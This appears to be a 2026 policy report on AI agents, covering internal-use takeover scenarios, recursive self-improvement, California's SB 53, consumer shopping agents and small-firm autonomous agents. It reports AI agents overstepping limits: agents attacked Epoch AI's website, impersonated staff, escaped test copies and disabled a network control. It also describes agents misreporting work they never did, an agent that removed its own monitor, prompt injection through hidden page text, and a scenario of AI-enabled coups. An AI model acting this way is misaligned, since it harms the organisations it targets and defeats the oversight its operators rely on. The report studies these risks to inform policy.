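In the second scenario, which does not require misaligned AI, a company rapidly improves its AI systems through better software alone, so outsiders see no new data centres or power contracts. Its AI workforce can be copied freely and never rests, which lets it outcompete firms in almost any sector. Regulators respond too slowly, and unions have little leverage over a company with few human workers.

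Stix and colleagues describe two ways this economic power could become political power. A government might come to depend on the company's systems for military or cyber operations, which would give its executives influence that nobody voted for. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access might use the system to plan a coup. An ordinary coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan, and capable AI could remove that protection.

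Almost all of this is still conjecture. Secrecy also looks harder to maintain than it did in 2025, because Anthropic publishes how much of its research Claude leads and outside evaluators have examined several developers from within. Staff can also speak out, as an Anthropic researcher did in September by resigning with a public warning that AI could "kill all humans" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). But developers choose what to disclose, and employees can only reveal what they know.

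A bank could do very little about this, since it cannot see who has unrestricted access inside its supplier. A government customer could do more. If it refused to rely on one company for its most important operations, it would make the first route to political power much harder, though it would not prevent a secret coup.

### Catastrophes that start outside

Stix and colleagues leave most misuse out of their report, but it is the best reason to think that release matters more than internal use. Somebody who wants AI's help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid first needs access to a capable model. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt such a thing. The expected number of such people is 0.005 among 5,000 employees and 100 among 100 million users. Employers also vet their staff and can monitor what they do. If a developer publishes a model's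 weights, anyone can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

Internal security still matters, because stealing an unreleased model's weights in effect releases it without safeguards. But a bank's limits on its own agents don't stop a criminal from using the same model through another account. The bank can press its supplier for better security against theft, though it may have no supplier to press if the model's weights are openly published.

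Loss of control might also start outside research laboratories. Companies could hand purchasing, hiring, trading and the running of power grids to agents one sensible step at a time. A firm that kept a person involved in every decision would be slower than its rivals, so firms would face constant pressure to remove people. Thousands of firms would be using the same few models, so a flaw in one model could appear at every firm using it at once. By then, switching the agents off might itself cause a disaster.

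Cautious customers matter most in this case, because the danger comes from what customers allow agents to do. A bank whose credit officers sign each loan decision keeps its agents out of those decisions and keeps staff who know how to make them. The bank's looser limits on software agents are less reassuring.

The internal and external accounts overlap. In the first Apollo scenario, the escaped system is hardest to remove because copies are running at the company's partners. The second scenario includes a government that has become dependent on outside AI. Customers' limits could therefore reduce how far a failure spreads, even if they did not affect whether it began.

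### Does faster research feed on itself?

Both Apollo scenarios become much less alarming if research automation gives developers only a modest or temporary boost. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They are mostly academic economists, and their lead author works at METR. They distinguish ordinary acceleration from self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue even if a developer stopped adding researchers and chips. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

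*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

where *r* is how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows, *e* is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and *k* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at about 1. They put *k* at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining term, *e*, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

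Their estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

and a total feedback strength of about 0.56. At that strength, a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 5.6 per cent, then about 3 per cent, and so on, adding up to roughly 23 per cent. Above 1, each further gain would be larger than the one before.

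METR's figure of 1.9 is compatible with this, because research can go almost twice as fast with AI's help and still slow down if new chips stop arriving.

The threshold may be closer than the average suggests, though. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model later told METR that they were 12 times as productive. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold productivity would cross the threshold if that model scored less than about seven points above Opus 4.8. This assumes both surveys are accurate, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

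Cunningham and colleagues also describe several bottlenecks. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and better algorithms may need more computing power before they help. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model takes two processes of 50 hours each and AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5. Further improvement to the fast process could save at most another half hour. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

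Progress might also be rapid only in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. This would make the second Apollo scenario, in which one company outcompetes everyone else in almost any sector, less plausible. It would be less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a system.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. Anthropic's 14-day rule for new frontier models directly lengthens that delay.

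In these models, customers matter mainly through the money they spend. Sales pay for chips, and more chips make better AI, so a bank slows the process slightly by buying less and speeds it up by buying more coding agents. This influence is limited because investors, not customers, supply most of the money developers spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

### Apollo's proposed safeguards

Stix and colleagues address their proposals to developers. They recommend several layers of protection, so that one may catch what another misses:

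- Test each highly capable system for scheming before any internal use.
- Decide who may use it and for what, with access based on need.
- Set up an oversight board and a dedicated team to supervise internal use through monitoring and human review.
- Tell selected staff and government agencies what the system can do before the company starts using it.
- Agree emergency plans with governments.

They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for this information.

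In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents seem to have been trying to understand how their cybersecurity test would score them, so testing them for scheming beforehand might well have found nothing. Strict rules about who could run a model with reduced safeguards, and on what network, would probably have helped more. Apollo studies scheming, which may partly explain why it lists that test first.

A developer could adopt all five measures without pressure from customers. It could also drop them, because they would be company policy, so the law matters.

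### How the law reaches internal use

California's SB 53 applies before a model goes on sale, although Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours has claimed that such laws do not. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), before a large developer uses a frontier model extensively inside the company, it must publish a framework explaining what risks it has assessed and why its precautions are adequate. The framework must address the risk that a model gets around internal oversight.

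New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, has similar rules. The European Union's AI Act works differently, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply. Kwon and Casper compared the three in January 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covers "extensive" use but does not define it | Same wording, but only within New York | Appears to cover systems a developer puts into service for its own use, except those solely for scientific research |
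| Reassessment | Quarterly summaries and a yearly review of the framework | Same | When capabilities change materially, as judged by the developer |
| What regulators receive | Confidential summaries of risk | Confidential summaries and a register of developers | A general safety framework, with detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required throughout a model's life |

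The gaps in scope matter most for research automation. A developer could argue that 40 researchers using a new model for three weeks is not yet extensive use. In Europe, it could argue that an agent that only runs experiments exists solely for scientific research. That argument would be weaker if the same agent also wrote code for the company's products.

Deciding when to reassess an internal system is difficult because it has no release date. Suppose a developer assesses an agent in January, connects it to the training computers in February and lets it start other agents in March. Each change makes the agent more dangerous, but neither American law defines which changes require an updated disclosure. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, a quarterly summary also covers as much progress as almost six months did at the earlier rate.

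Regulators see much less of AI development than of some other industries. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit their plans before clinical trials begin. Under SB 53, officials receive summaries of a developer's assessments rather than the underlying test data, and no independent party has to check them. The law also lets developers replace the quarterly schedule for these summaries with another "reasonable" one of their choosing, according to the state's guidance, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

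Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments require developers to report some types of incident only if they cause actual harm, so an agent that escapes but is caught before doing harm may go unreported. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency is not enough and notes that the law holds developers to their own commitments. A developer can therefore reduce its obligations under the law by making fewer commitments.

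Another amendment removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure, so a bank that wants to choose its supplier on that basis cannot read them. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests either, and that companies may have trade secrets redacted from the versions sent to legislators and the governor. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how an agent evaded a monitor could help somebody else do the same. But the law leaves buyers almost as uninformed about internal agents as they were before.

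### What California may do next

The break-ins of 2026 led California to consider much stronger rules. The Governor of California (2026) announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* that a state report recommended mandatory standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and power to cap recursive self-improvement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state might also assign evaluators to developers, so that evaluators would not depend for work on the companies they examine.

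The proposed shutdown power would apply when officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, but that the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and the developer could challenge the order in court.

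None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that it must act quickly because AI might be able to do essentially all the work of building its successors by summer 2027. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues does not include a date for when AI progress might become self-sustaining.

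### The case against heavier rules

Opponents can point out that nobody yet knows which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by letting developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own precautions while the state collects evidence and checks their claims.

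A cap on automated research would be particularly hard to write because an agent might use the same model and chips to repair a safety monitor and to speed up a training run. A cap that covered both tasks would slow safety work, while one that exempted safety work would give developers a reason to label more of their research as safety. The cap could also give an advantage to less careful developers beyond California's reach. And if the feedback is still well below the self-sustaining level, the cap would cause these problems before the danger had arrived.

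The think tank IFP proposes building up the government's expertise instead. It wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI. It also wants policy to speed up defensive uses of AI.

These are good reasons to be careful about a cap but much weaker objections to disclosure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research, one of the numbers they most need. In their model, *e* is roughly the share of the research budget spent this way, multiplied by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. If the factor is 0.3, the feedback would become self-sustaining when about half of all research spending went on running AI, but if it is 0.15, that could not happen through this route. The factor comes from older studies and could be badly wrong, but California's proposed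 disclosure of computing power would at least show officials whether the share was near 5 per cent or 50.

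## Consumer agents for browsing and shopping

Some of the most popular agents browse websites, manage email and shop for individuals. A bank's staff decide what an agent may do before their colleagues use it, but a consumer usually decides alone, often by tapping "allow" on a phone. Consumer agents still have quite a few limits, most of them set by payment companies, shops and the developers themselves. This suggests that the caution of business buyers is not the main thing limiting agents.

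### How an agent uses a website

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a kettle for under £40. The agent opens a shop's website, and the software around the model sends the model a description of the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on browser agent security, explains that this description can be text, an image or both. With text, the software numbers each button and box, the model replies with the number to click, such as 1582, and the software clicks it. With an image, the model instead gives the screen position to click. As with a coding agent, the cycle repeats until the kettle is in the basket or the agent gets stuck.

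The agent has to act as the customer to pay. Perplexity, an AI search company, built an agent into its web browser, Comet, that can log in to a customer's shopping accounts and place orders. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, works in a remote browser instead, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, each have a cloud computer and can work around the clock. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they sign in to websites with saved passwords that the model cannot see. When a dot has no task, it can look through connected apps for useful work but cannot send messages or change anything. Hiding the passwords makes them harder to steal, but a dot that has signed in could still misuse the account.

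### How many people use them

The figures below count different things. The Information reported ChatGPT agent's peak, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* summarizes The Information's later report of the decline. The estimate for Codex and ChatGPT Work, another of OpenAI's agents, comes from The Next Web. Mark Zuckerberg gave investors the figures for Meta's Muse, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*.

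| Product | Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 4 million | Paying subscribers who used it in a week |
| ChatGPT agent | Some months later | Under 1 million | The same |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | About 10 million | Weekly users of the two combined, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Muse | Late October 2026 | Over 10 million | Everyone in the US and Canada who had started using it |
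| Muse | Late October 2026 | About 2.5 million | Daily users, at a quarter of the figure above |

At its peak, ChatGPT agent reached about 11 per cent of paying subscribers. OpenAI missed its goal of reaching 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, presumably because that group included the far larger number of non-paying users. According to The Decoder, some people did not know the agent existed and others did not know what to use it for. It was also slow and unreliable.

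Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, found similar problems when they asked 31 people to try typical tasks on Manus and OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents often worked differently from what the participants expected and collaborated poorly.

Muse has done better so far. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that 23 per cent of Muse's users were still using it after 14 days, compared with an average of 16 per cent for rivals including ChatGPT and Claude. But Muse is free, while ChatGPT agent's 4 million users were all paying subscribers, so Muse's larger number of users does not show that people value it more.

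Perplexity does not seem to have published a comparable count for Comet. The best evidence on Comet's users is an early study of Perplexity. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites that study as finding that people in knowledge-intensive occupations used Comet's agent most, so many of these "consumers" may have been using it for work.

Google has been slower with browsing agents. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to detect them online, left out Google's Project Mariner because it was still in beta and could not complete the test tasks. In November 2026, Google began letting Canadians buy from some shops inside its Gemini app and AI search, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, a Polish article on the new payment services.

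### Few completed orders

Zuckerberg said shopping is the most common use of Muse, but press accounts differ on how much people buy. Marketing Brew reports that over 25 per cent of users had shopped with it and that the average purchase was above $200, while Asianet Newsable applies the $200 average only to that quarter of users. If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million in seven weeks. But somebody who "shopped" with Muse may only have compared prices, so the total could be much lower.

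Companies that receive the orders report far less activity. Uber completed 320 million rides and deliveries in the last week of October, according to ITHome's *智能体叫车、点外卖“水土不服”，优步、DoorDash 高管称没多少人用*, which relays a Business Insider report. Agents placed about 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, or about one in 635,000 of the combined total. The delivery company DoorDash had received only a few hundred agent orders in total.

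Both sets of figures may be right. Finding a good pushchair for $200 can take an evening, and an agent can save most of that time. Ordering a taxi in an app takes a few seconds, so an agent saves almost no time.

### Confirmations and hidden instructions

Confirmation steps in consumer agents resemble a bank's approval rule. OpenAI's Operator asked users to confirm before it completed a transaction, required them to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks. OpenAI built these safeguards partly because of prompt injection, in which a website contains instructions meant for the agent. The *Operator System Card* describes these instructions as a way to mislead the model away from what the user intended.

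For example, a product review might contain a line in white text on a white background telling the agent to email the customer's order history to a stranger. The customer cannot see the line, but the model may read it and follow it instead of the customer's request. OpenAI trained the model to resist these attacks and added a monitor that checks the screen and pauses the agent if something looks suspicious.

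Comet was much less restricted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of what developers disclose about their agents, gave it the highest autonomy rating of any agent it covered. Once started, Comet ran on its own without approval steps like ChatGPT agent's, and the reviewers found no outside testing or safety evaluation specific to the agent. Perplexity may have had unpublished safeguards, but a customer comparing the two products could not have known about them.

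Muse can ask users to confirm its actions, but it also lets them skip those confirmations. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, asked it to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave him Robb's address, and messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" when Robb was not available. Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian summary of an Associated Press report, says that Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected the account. He still expected Muse to ask before accepting offers or sharing personal details. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the misunderstanding to the difference between approving a task and approving each action within it. A bank's administrators could have removed the "always allow" option for everyone, but Robb, as an individual consumer, set his own permissions.

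Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee received bank balances that were not his, although he had never shared an account with Muse. Another found that it had read a notification from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta called these isolated incidents and said that many of the apparent leaks were hallucinations, meaning details the model had made up. That may well be true of the bank balances, but it would not explain the Signal notification, because Reuters reproduced that kind of access in tests with Signal's staff.

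### Payment companies and shops

Payment companies impose the tightest limit on purchases. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa for some American subscribers to its Pro plan. Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) reports that the agent finds a product, and the customer checks the shop, items, price and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network supplies a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* adds that each substitute number works for only one purchase, so a thief could not reuse it.

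The scan also records the customer's agreement, which helps if the customer later disputes the charge. This is the closest consumer agents come to a regulated buyer's caution, although the cautious companies here supply a service to the developer and don't buy its product. American Express said it deliberately limited the launch to begin in a contained environment.

OpenAI says it will eventually let customers approve purchases in advance, within limits on price, product type or time. Walmart has announced that its customers will approve each purchase by default but will be able to let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. The requirement to approve every purchase may therefore be temporary.

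Sellers can also refuse agents altogether. United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Delta also bans agent purchases. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the product (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon said it did so because Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details (Digital Trends, *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*). Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords and that a separate monitoring agent, Sentinel, approves anything Muse sends online.

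Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out, because it sells advertising on its site and has its own shopping agents. Its Buy for Me feature purchases goods from other companies' websites, but Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of secretly entering customers' accounts through Comet. Amazon says Perplexity had agreed to pause shopping by its agent, then started again and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site.

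In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a US law against computer hacking. To win under that law, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself intentionally entered a computer without permission, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon, because Comet shops there only when a user directs it to, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left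 its decision in place.

The ruling concerns only the temporary ban. The lawsuit continues, and Amazon may still have claims under its terms of use. For now, the decision makes it harder for shops to use hacking law to keep agents out. But the court's reasoning also gives developers an incentive to keep the user involved. If an agent noticed that the coffee was running out and ordered more without being asked, it would be harder to argue that the user had accessed the shop. The court has not ruled on that kind of agent, but OpenAI and Meta are moving towards it.

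### Consumers and businesses want different kinds of autonomy

Developers of consumer agents have a financial incentive to remove approval steps. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse arranges, and that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Facebook and Instagram, which earn several hundred dollars a year per American user. If Meta charged a hypothetical 2 per cent and wanted $300 a year from each user, each would have to spend $15,000 a year through Muse. At $200 a purchase, that would mean 75 approvals a year, which hardly anyone would mind. At $20 a purchase, it would mean 750, and many people would rather set a spending limit than approve each one. Meta's income from Muse would therefore depend on how willing customers are to let it make small purchases by itself.

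Consumers are currently not very willing to let agents shop for them. In a survey by Okta, which sells identity-checking software, only 31 per cent of respondents said they would let an agent complete a purchase without checking it. Okta benefits from worries about unauthorised purchases, but the low number of orders placed through agents at Uber and DoorDash suggests that the reluctance is real.

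When business customers pay by use, developers earn more from longer runs, whereas every extra step for a free Muse user adds to Meta's costs. Zuckerberg wants to make Muse at least ten times cheaper to run within a year. Developers of consumer agents therefore want agents that have access to many accounts and finish quickly, while those selling to software teams want agents that can work alone for hours.

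Long unattended work is much closer to research automation than browsing and shopping are, so business demand for coding agents probably does more than consumer demand to encourage the autonomy that most worries safety researchers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of who uses Codex, gives this some support. It describes individual users' work with the agent as varied and often poorly integrated into their routines, while OpenAI's staff can use it without limits.

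Some products serve both consumers and businesses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that a journalist's dot drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. The Geek's Russian article *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus* reports that OpenAI has since opened dots to its cheaper Plus plan and that they are on by default in its Enterprise plan. A bank that does not want them may have to turn them off.

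### Personal losses and larger dangers

Most of the harm these agents have caused so far is personal, such as a stranger coming to someone's door or a private message ending up in the wrong place. Some of it has affected people who never chose to use an agent, such as the sister who sent the Signal message.

An attack on many agents at once could do more damage. Suppose criminals hid an instruction on a popular shopping page, 1 per cent of Muse's 2.5 million daily users sent their agents there, and one attack in ten succeeded. If the 2,500 victims lost $200 each, the total would be $500,000. That is serious, but banks and card companies already deal with fraud of this size, and Meta could block the page.

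The strongest link to catastrophic risk is misuse of the underlying model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Live Science's *OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can control your PC to do tasks* explains that the ability to act might add to the danger, because an agent can search suppliers' websites, fill in order forms and perhaps help someone get around basic checks.

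Confirmation steps would not stop someone from using an agent to help make a weapon, because that person would approve every step. The steps protect users from their own agents. Protection against misuse has to come from the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring and checks by the suppliers.

Loss of control seems less likely to begin with consumer agents than with agents inside a developer. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety claims for the product, criticizes the company for saying nothing about misalignment at launch. Dots now run on GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the internal agent that removed its own monitor. But a consumer's dot works on its own cloud computer with that person's accounts. It has no evident access to the model's weights or to the computers that train its successor, while an agent doing research inside OpenAI may have such access.

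## Small firms that sell or run fully autonomous agents

Small businesses also buy agents, and few have a compliance department like a bank's or a payment company checking each purchase. Some startups sell them "AI employees", agents with a job title and often a human first name. These agents mostly work in sales, customer support or programming, where buyers have few legal duties about their decisions. The buyers' own caution is unlikely to limit these agents.

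### Alice, Ava and Devin

11x sells a sales agent called Alice to companies that want more customers without hiring more salespeople. According to its marketing, Alice finds likely buyers, researches them, writes to them and books meetings at any hour. The work can run unattended until somebody replies.

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that 11x had been displaying the names of companies that were not its customers. One of them, the sales-data company ZoomInfo, said it had only run a short trial, in which the agent did significantly worse than ZoomInfo's sales staff. Former employees told TechCrunch that many early customers had left. They spoke anonymously, so ZoomInfo's public statement deserves more weight. However, ZoomInfo sells sales software itself and has little reason to praise a rival.

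Artisan's agent, Ava, does much the same job. The company is best known for San Francisco billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans", though it continued to hire people. In April 2025, it reported about 250 customers and about $5 million in annual recurring revenue. That is roughly $20,000 a year per customer, far less than an American salesperson costs.

The clearest check on Artisan came from LinkedIn, which temporarily removed the company from its site around the end of 2025. Artisan's chief executive told TechCrunch that LinkedIn had objected to the use of LinkedIn's name on Artisan's website and to data brokers that had copied LinkedIn members' details without permission. LinkedIn let Artisan back after Artisan made changes. As with Amazon and shopping agents, the caution came from a business whose site the product relied on.

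Cognition launched Devin in 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". A customer describes a task, and Devin works on it alone on a cloud computer until it submits a proposed change to the code, which a programmer normally accepts or rejects. In January 2025, three researchers at Answer.AI, a small AI lab, reported that Devin had failed at 14 of the 20 tasks they gave it, succeeded at three and given unclear results on the other three. Late that year Cognition said that customers were accepting 67 per cent of Devin's proposed changes, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. Devin had probably improved, but customers had also had a year to learn which tasks to give it.

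Models have improved a great deal since these reports, so the early failures are a poor guide to how well Alice or Devin works now. They are better evidence that startups sell autonomy before it is reliable. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a broader University of California, Berkeley test in which leading AI systems completed only about one in four tasks from real professional work.

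An agent with that success rate can still be worth buying. Suppose each attempt costs $5 and a person needs ten minutes, or another $5 of working time, to check the result. Four attempts then cost $40 and produce one success, which is cheap if the job would have taken someone half a day. But the saving depends on a person checking every result, and the marketing suggests buyers don't need one.

### A company with one human decision-maker

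The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed his startup, HurumoAI, with AI agents and kept himself as the only human decision-maker (Gülen, 2025). He wanted to test Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company.

Ratliff wrote in Wired that his agents reported work that had never happened. After he made a casual remark about a company outing, they messaged each other to plan it until they ran out of the credit he had bought for them, which stopped them much as a spending cap would stop a coding agent. The mistake cost Ratliff very little and harmed nobody else, which is typical when a small firm's agent wastes time.

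### What a small buyer can lose

Small buyers have two financial reasons to supervise agents less than banks do. The first is that approval can cost more than the agent saves. If a sales agent writes 10,000 emails a month and someone spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take about 83 hours. At £20 an hour, that is nearly £1,700 a month, which could wipe out the saving. The second is that a wrong email usually irritates a stranger but costs the sender little.

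The second reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company's expected yearly loss from an accident is roughly

*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

where *p* is the chance of the accident in a year, *L* is the harm it does and *A* is the company's assets. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing £2 million of harm to other people, and that approval steps costing £3,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is £20,000, so a bank that would have to pay for all of it has good reason to add the steps. A startup with £50,000 of assets has an expected loss of only £500, so it saves money by leaving them out.

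This gap would remain even if the owner were sensible and well informed, and it is widest for the largest harms. It matters for catastrophic risk because a small firm can now rent a model that could do far more damage than the firm could ever pay for. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap by making the firm pay in advance for the risk, but insurers would first need enough accident data to price it.

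Small firms do have some legal duties. American regulators ruled in February 2024 that the rules on robocalls, which generally require consent, also cover AI-generated voices. That restricts sales agents that make phone calls, though enforcement usually begins only after someone complains.

### The terms of a rented model

Startups usually rent models from frontier developers, whose terms could provide some of the caution that small buyers lack. Unlike a regulator, the developer receives every request the agent makes to the model and can cut off the startup's access.

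The terms require the most caution where the law already does. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance, employment, medicine and law. A startup whose agent screens loan applicants must therefore include human review, but one whose agent writes sales emails or ordinary software need not. Other rules in the policies, such as those against fraud, spam and impersonation, apply to everyone, but they forbid particular conduct and don't limit the agent's autonomy.

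Enforcement also tends to come late. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so a good deal of misuse probably continues for some time before the company acts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. Developers generally use such programmes to give vetted customers capabilities withheld from others. This can keep the riskiest capabilities from an unknown startup, but it does not affect how long the startup leaves an ordinary agent running.

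AI developers can quickly cut off a startup's access to their models. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Cognition bought Windsurf the following month. Anthropic's reason was commercial rivalry, not safety, but a developer could use the same power to enforce a safety rule.

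The threat is weaker against a startup that can move to another developer or use a model with openly published weights, as many users of free agent software do. Cognition has released its own coding models. If only one developer imposed stricter terms, it would probably lose some startups to its rivals, and those startups would run their agents much as before.

### An impossible task and a real website

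In October 2026, agents run by the AI safety research firm Trajectory Labs repeatedly tried to get into a real organisation's website. Trajectory Labs does not sell AI employees, but it was in much the same position as a startup that does, because it ran dozens of unattended agents on what it said was a frontier developer's model.

The target was Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Trajectory Labs asked its agents for the answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. The researchers wanted to see whether agents with an impossible task would turn to unauthorised methods, even with the developer's built-in protections switched on.

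On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live site for administrators' login details and private records of the benchmark, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and gave the agents a way to write to its staff. In three hours the agents made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up and sent 487 messages, some of them posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs found out only when it later read the agents' records, and told Epoch the next morning.

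Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs had not asked Epoch's permission before the tests began. The two organisations then agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy and found their way back to the real site. Trajectory Labs added two more barriers, and agents got around both. The agents had also set up a shared message board to exchange methods, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

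Epoch agreed in advance to further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents again bombarded the decoy and impersonated people. When Trajectory Labs moved them to systems with no network connection, they tried to disable a fake control that appeared to be blocking the network, and succeeded in all three complete runs. The company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

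Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) confirms that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not verify this. Trajectory Labs should know, since it chose the model, but Epoch's caution is reasonable. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about Google's safeguards than about agents in general.

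The instructions were extreme, so the incident cannot show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But nobody told the agents to break in or pretend to be employees. The owner of a small firm could innocently give a sales agent a similarly impossible task by telling it not to stop until it had booked ten meetings when only six customers were interested.

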